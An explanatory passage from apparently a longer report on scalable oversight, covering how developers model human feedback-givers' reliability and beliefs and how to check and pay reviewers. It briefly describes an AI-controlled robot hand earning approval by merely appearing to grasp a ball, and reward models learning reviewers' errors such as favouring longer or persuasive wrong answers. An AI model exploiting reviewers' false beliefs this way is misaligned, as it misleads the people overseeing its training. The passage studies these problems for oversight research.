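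Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate β. If a reviewer picks the worse of two items in a share *P* of comparisons, their β is proportional to ln(1/*P* − 1). The logarithm is 1.39 for a reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time and 2.94 for one who is wrong 5% of the time. The organiser has to know which item is worse, so this method still requires test questions.

In a simulation with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, far larger than the smaller true value, though Freedman and colleagues call the estimates accurate. They warn that biased estimates could lead the algorithm to consult some groups of people less often.

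### Modelling what the reviewer believed

A reviewer's score may accurately reflect their values but be based on a false belief about the output. In one early experiment, people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if the hand had grasped the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attributing the approval to what the reviewer thought had happened. The developer would then conclude that people value grasping the ball, and would reward the robot for grasping it.

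For each feature *k* of an output, let *R*ₖ be the value the reviewer places on it, λₖ how strongly the output really has it, and εₖ how strongly the reviewer believes the output has it. Then

output's true value = Σ λₖ*R*ₖ

reviewer's score = Σ εₖ*R*ₖ

The developer observes a reviewer's scores, assumes a model of the reviewer's beliefs, and solves for the reviewer's values. Lang and Forré illustrate this with undetected security holes in code, and a simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works.

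| Program | What it contains | What the reviewer believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Works | 2 |
| B | Works but has a hidden security hole | Works | 2 |
| C | Works but has an obvious security hole | Works but has a security hole | −8 |

A developer who has scores only for A and B and ignores the reviewer's beliefs will conclude that security holes do no harm. If the developer knows that the reviewer missed the hole in B, those two scores are consistent with any value for a hole, even a positive one. Once C's score is added, a hole must be worth −10, because a working program is worth 2, and the developer can correct B's score to −8.

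In general, the reviewer's values remain ambiguous if two sets of assumed values would produce the same scores but give some possible output different true values. Unless the developer has other information about those values, the reviewer must recognise each kind of fault in at least one example. The nine generalists in the cryptography example never recognise a cryptographic fault, so the developer couldn't learn how bad one is even from a perfect model of their beliefs. The developer would need an example the generalists understand, or the specialist's verdict.

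Nobody can write down a reviewer's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré prove that a broader model of them can work if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest using the internal features of a capable AI model to describe outputs. They would represent a reviewer's more limited understanding by using an earlier version of the AI or instructing the AI to think like a typical human reviewer. The proposal is theoretical, and they call parts of it speculative.

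### Checking and paying reviewers

An organiser needs data about reviewers to build any of these models, but comparisons of acceptable answers often have no reference label. Liu and colleagues assume that a reviewer considers an item carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. The organiser can compare the reviewer's verdicts with an expert's, or show some items twice and check whether the reviewer gives the same answer:

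P(agrees with expert) = ½ + *c*η/2

P(repeats own answer) = ½ + (1 − δ)η/2

Here *c* is higher when the reviewer and the expert both clearly prefer the same answers, and δ/2 is the chance that a careful reviewer changes their mind.

Suppose that every pair contains one answer that a careful reviewer and an expert each have a 70% chance of preferring, independently of each other. A reviewer who is always careful will agree with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful on only 80% of items will agree 56.4% of the time. Telling these two reviewers apart with a 5% risk of error either way would take about 10,000 expert checks. If a careful reviewer repeats their own answer 95% of the time, the same two reviewers will be consistent on 95% and 86% of repeated items, and about 110 repeats are enough to tell them apart.

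The calculation above counts only agreements, but Liu and colleagues also considered an ideal test that used the true probability of each preference. Even that test needed 100 to 500 checks per reviewer on three of four preference datasets. They note that a company able to pay for so many expert checks could hire the experts to label the data instead.

Consistency doesn't measure what reviewers know, because people who lack knowledge tend to repeat their mistakes. A reviewer who always chooses the longer answer will score perfectly for consistency, even though that habit is the kind of systematic error that a reward model learns.

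Liu and colleagues then compare two ways to pay reviewers based on these checks. One gives a bonus to anyone who passes a threshold, and the other raises pay in proportion to the score. Under both, the company does worse than if it could observe quality directly, but this loss shrinks as the number of checks, *n*, grows. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) with the bonus and 1/*n* with proportional pay. Increasing *n* from 100 to 400 would reduce it by about 56% with the bonus and 75% with proportional pay.

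No payment scheme can improve on the 1/*n* rate in their model, but these rates apply to large numbers of checks, so a bonus could still be better when there are few. The model also lets reviewers choose any level of effort, whereas earlier research found that bonuses work best when reviewers choose between a limited number of levels. Either scheme would reward a reviewer who always picks the longer answer.

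### When the model of the reviewer is wrong

Freedman and colleagues cite evidence that wrong assumptions about how people give feedback can seriously distort what an algorithm learns. One such assumption is that all reviewers are equally reliable. Suppose medical reviewers have a β of 0.5 and code reviewers have a β of 2, but the developer assumes a β of 1 for everyone. An improvement worth 1 in each field will appear to be worth 0.5 in medicine and 2 in code, so the reward model will value the code improvement four times as highly.

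Lowering β can also make a systematic error worse. Suppose reviewers prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one 70% of the time. For any positive β, the formula implies that the answer chosen more often is better, here by ln(0.7/0.3)/β. With a β of 1, the wrong answer appears better by 0.85. If the organiser trusts the reviewers less and lowers β to 0.5, the apparent difference doubles to 1.69, because unreliable reviewers would agree this often only if the difference were large. Lowering β for these reviewers helps when more reliable reviewers have judged the same comparison, because the more reliable verdicts then have more influence.

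A developer with a wrong model of a reviewer's beliefs can even overrule a correct verdict. In the example with three programs, suppose the reviewer did notice the hole in B but knew the program would run only on an isolated test machine, where the hole was harmless. Their score of 2 would be right. A developer who assumed they had missed the hole would change the score to −8 and train the AI model on the wrong score.

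To catch such errors, a developer can use the model of the reviewer to predict reviewers' verdicts on new items with known faults, then compare the predictions with the real verdicts. The items should come from the latest version of the AI, because training may have removed the faults that reviewers used to catch.
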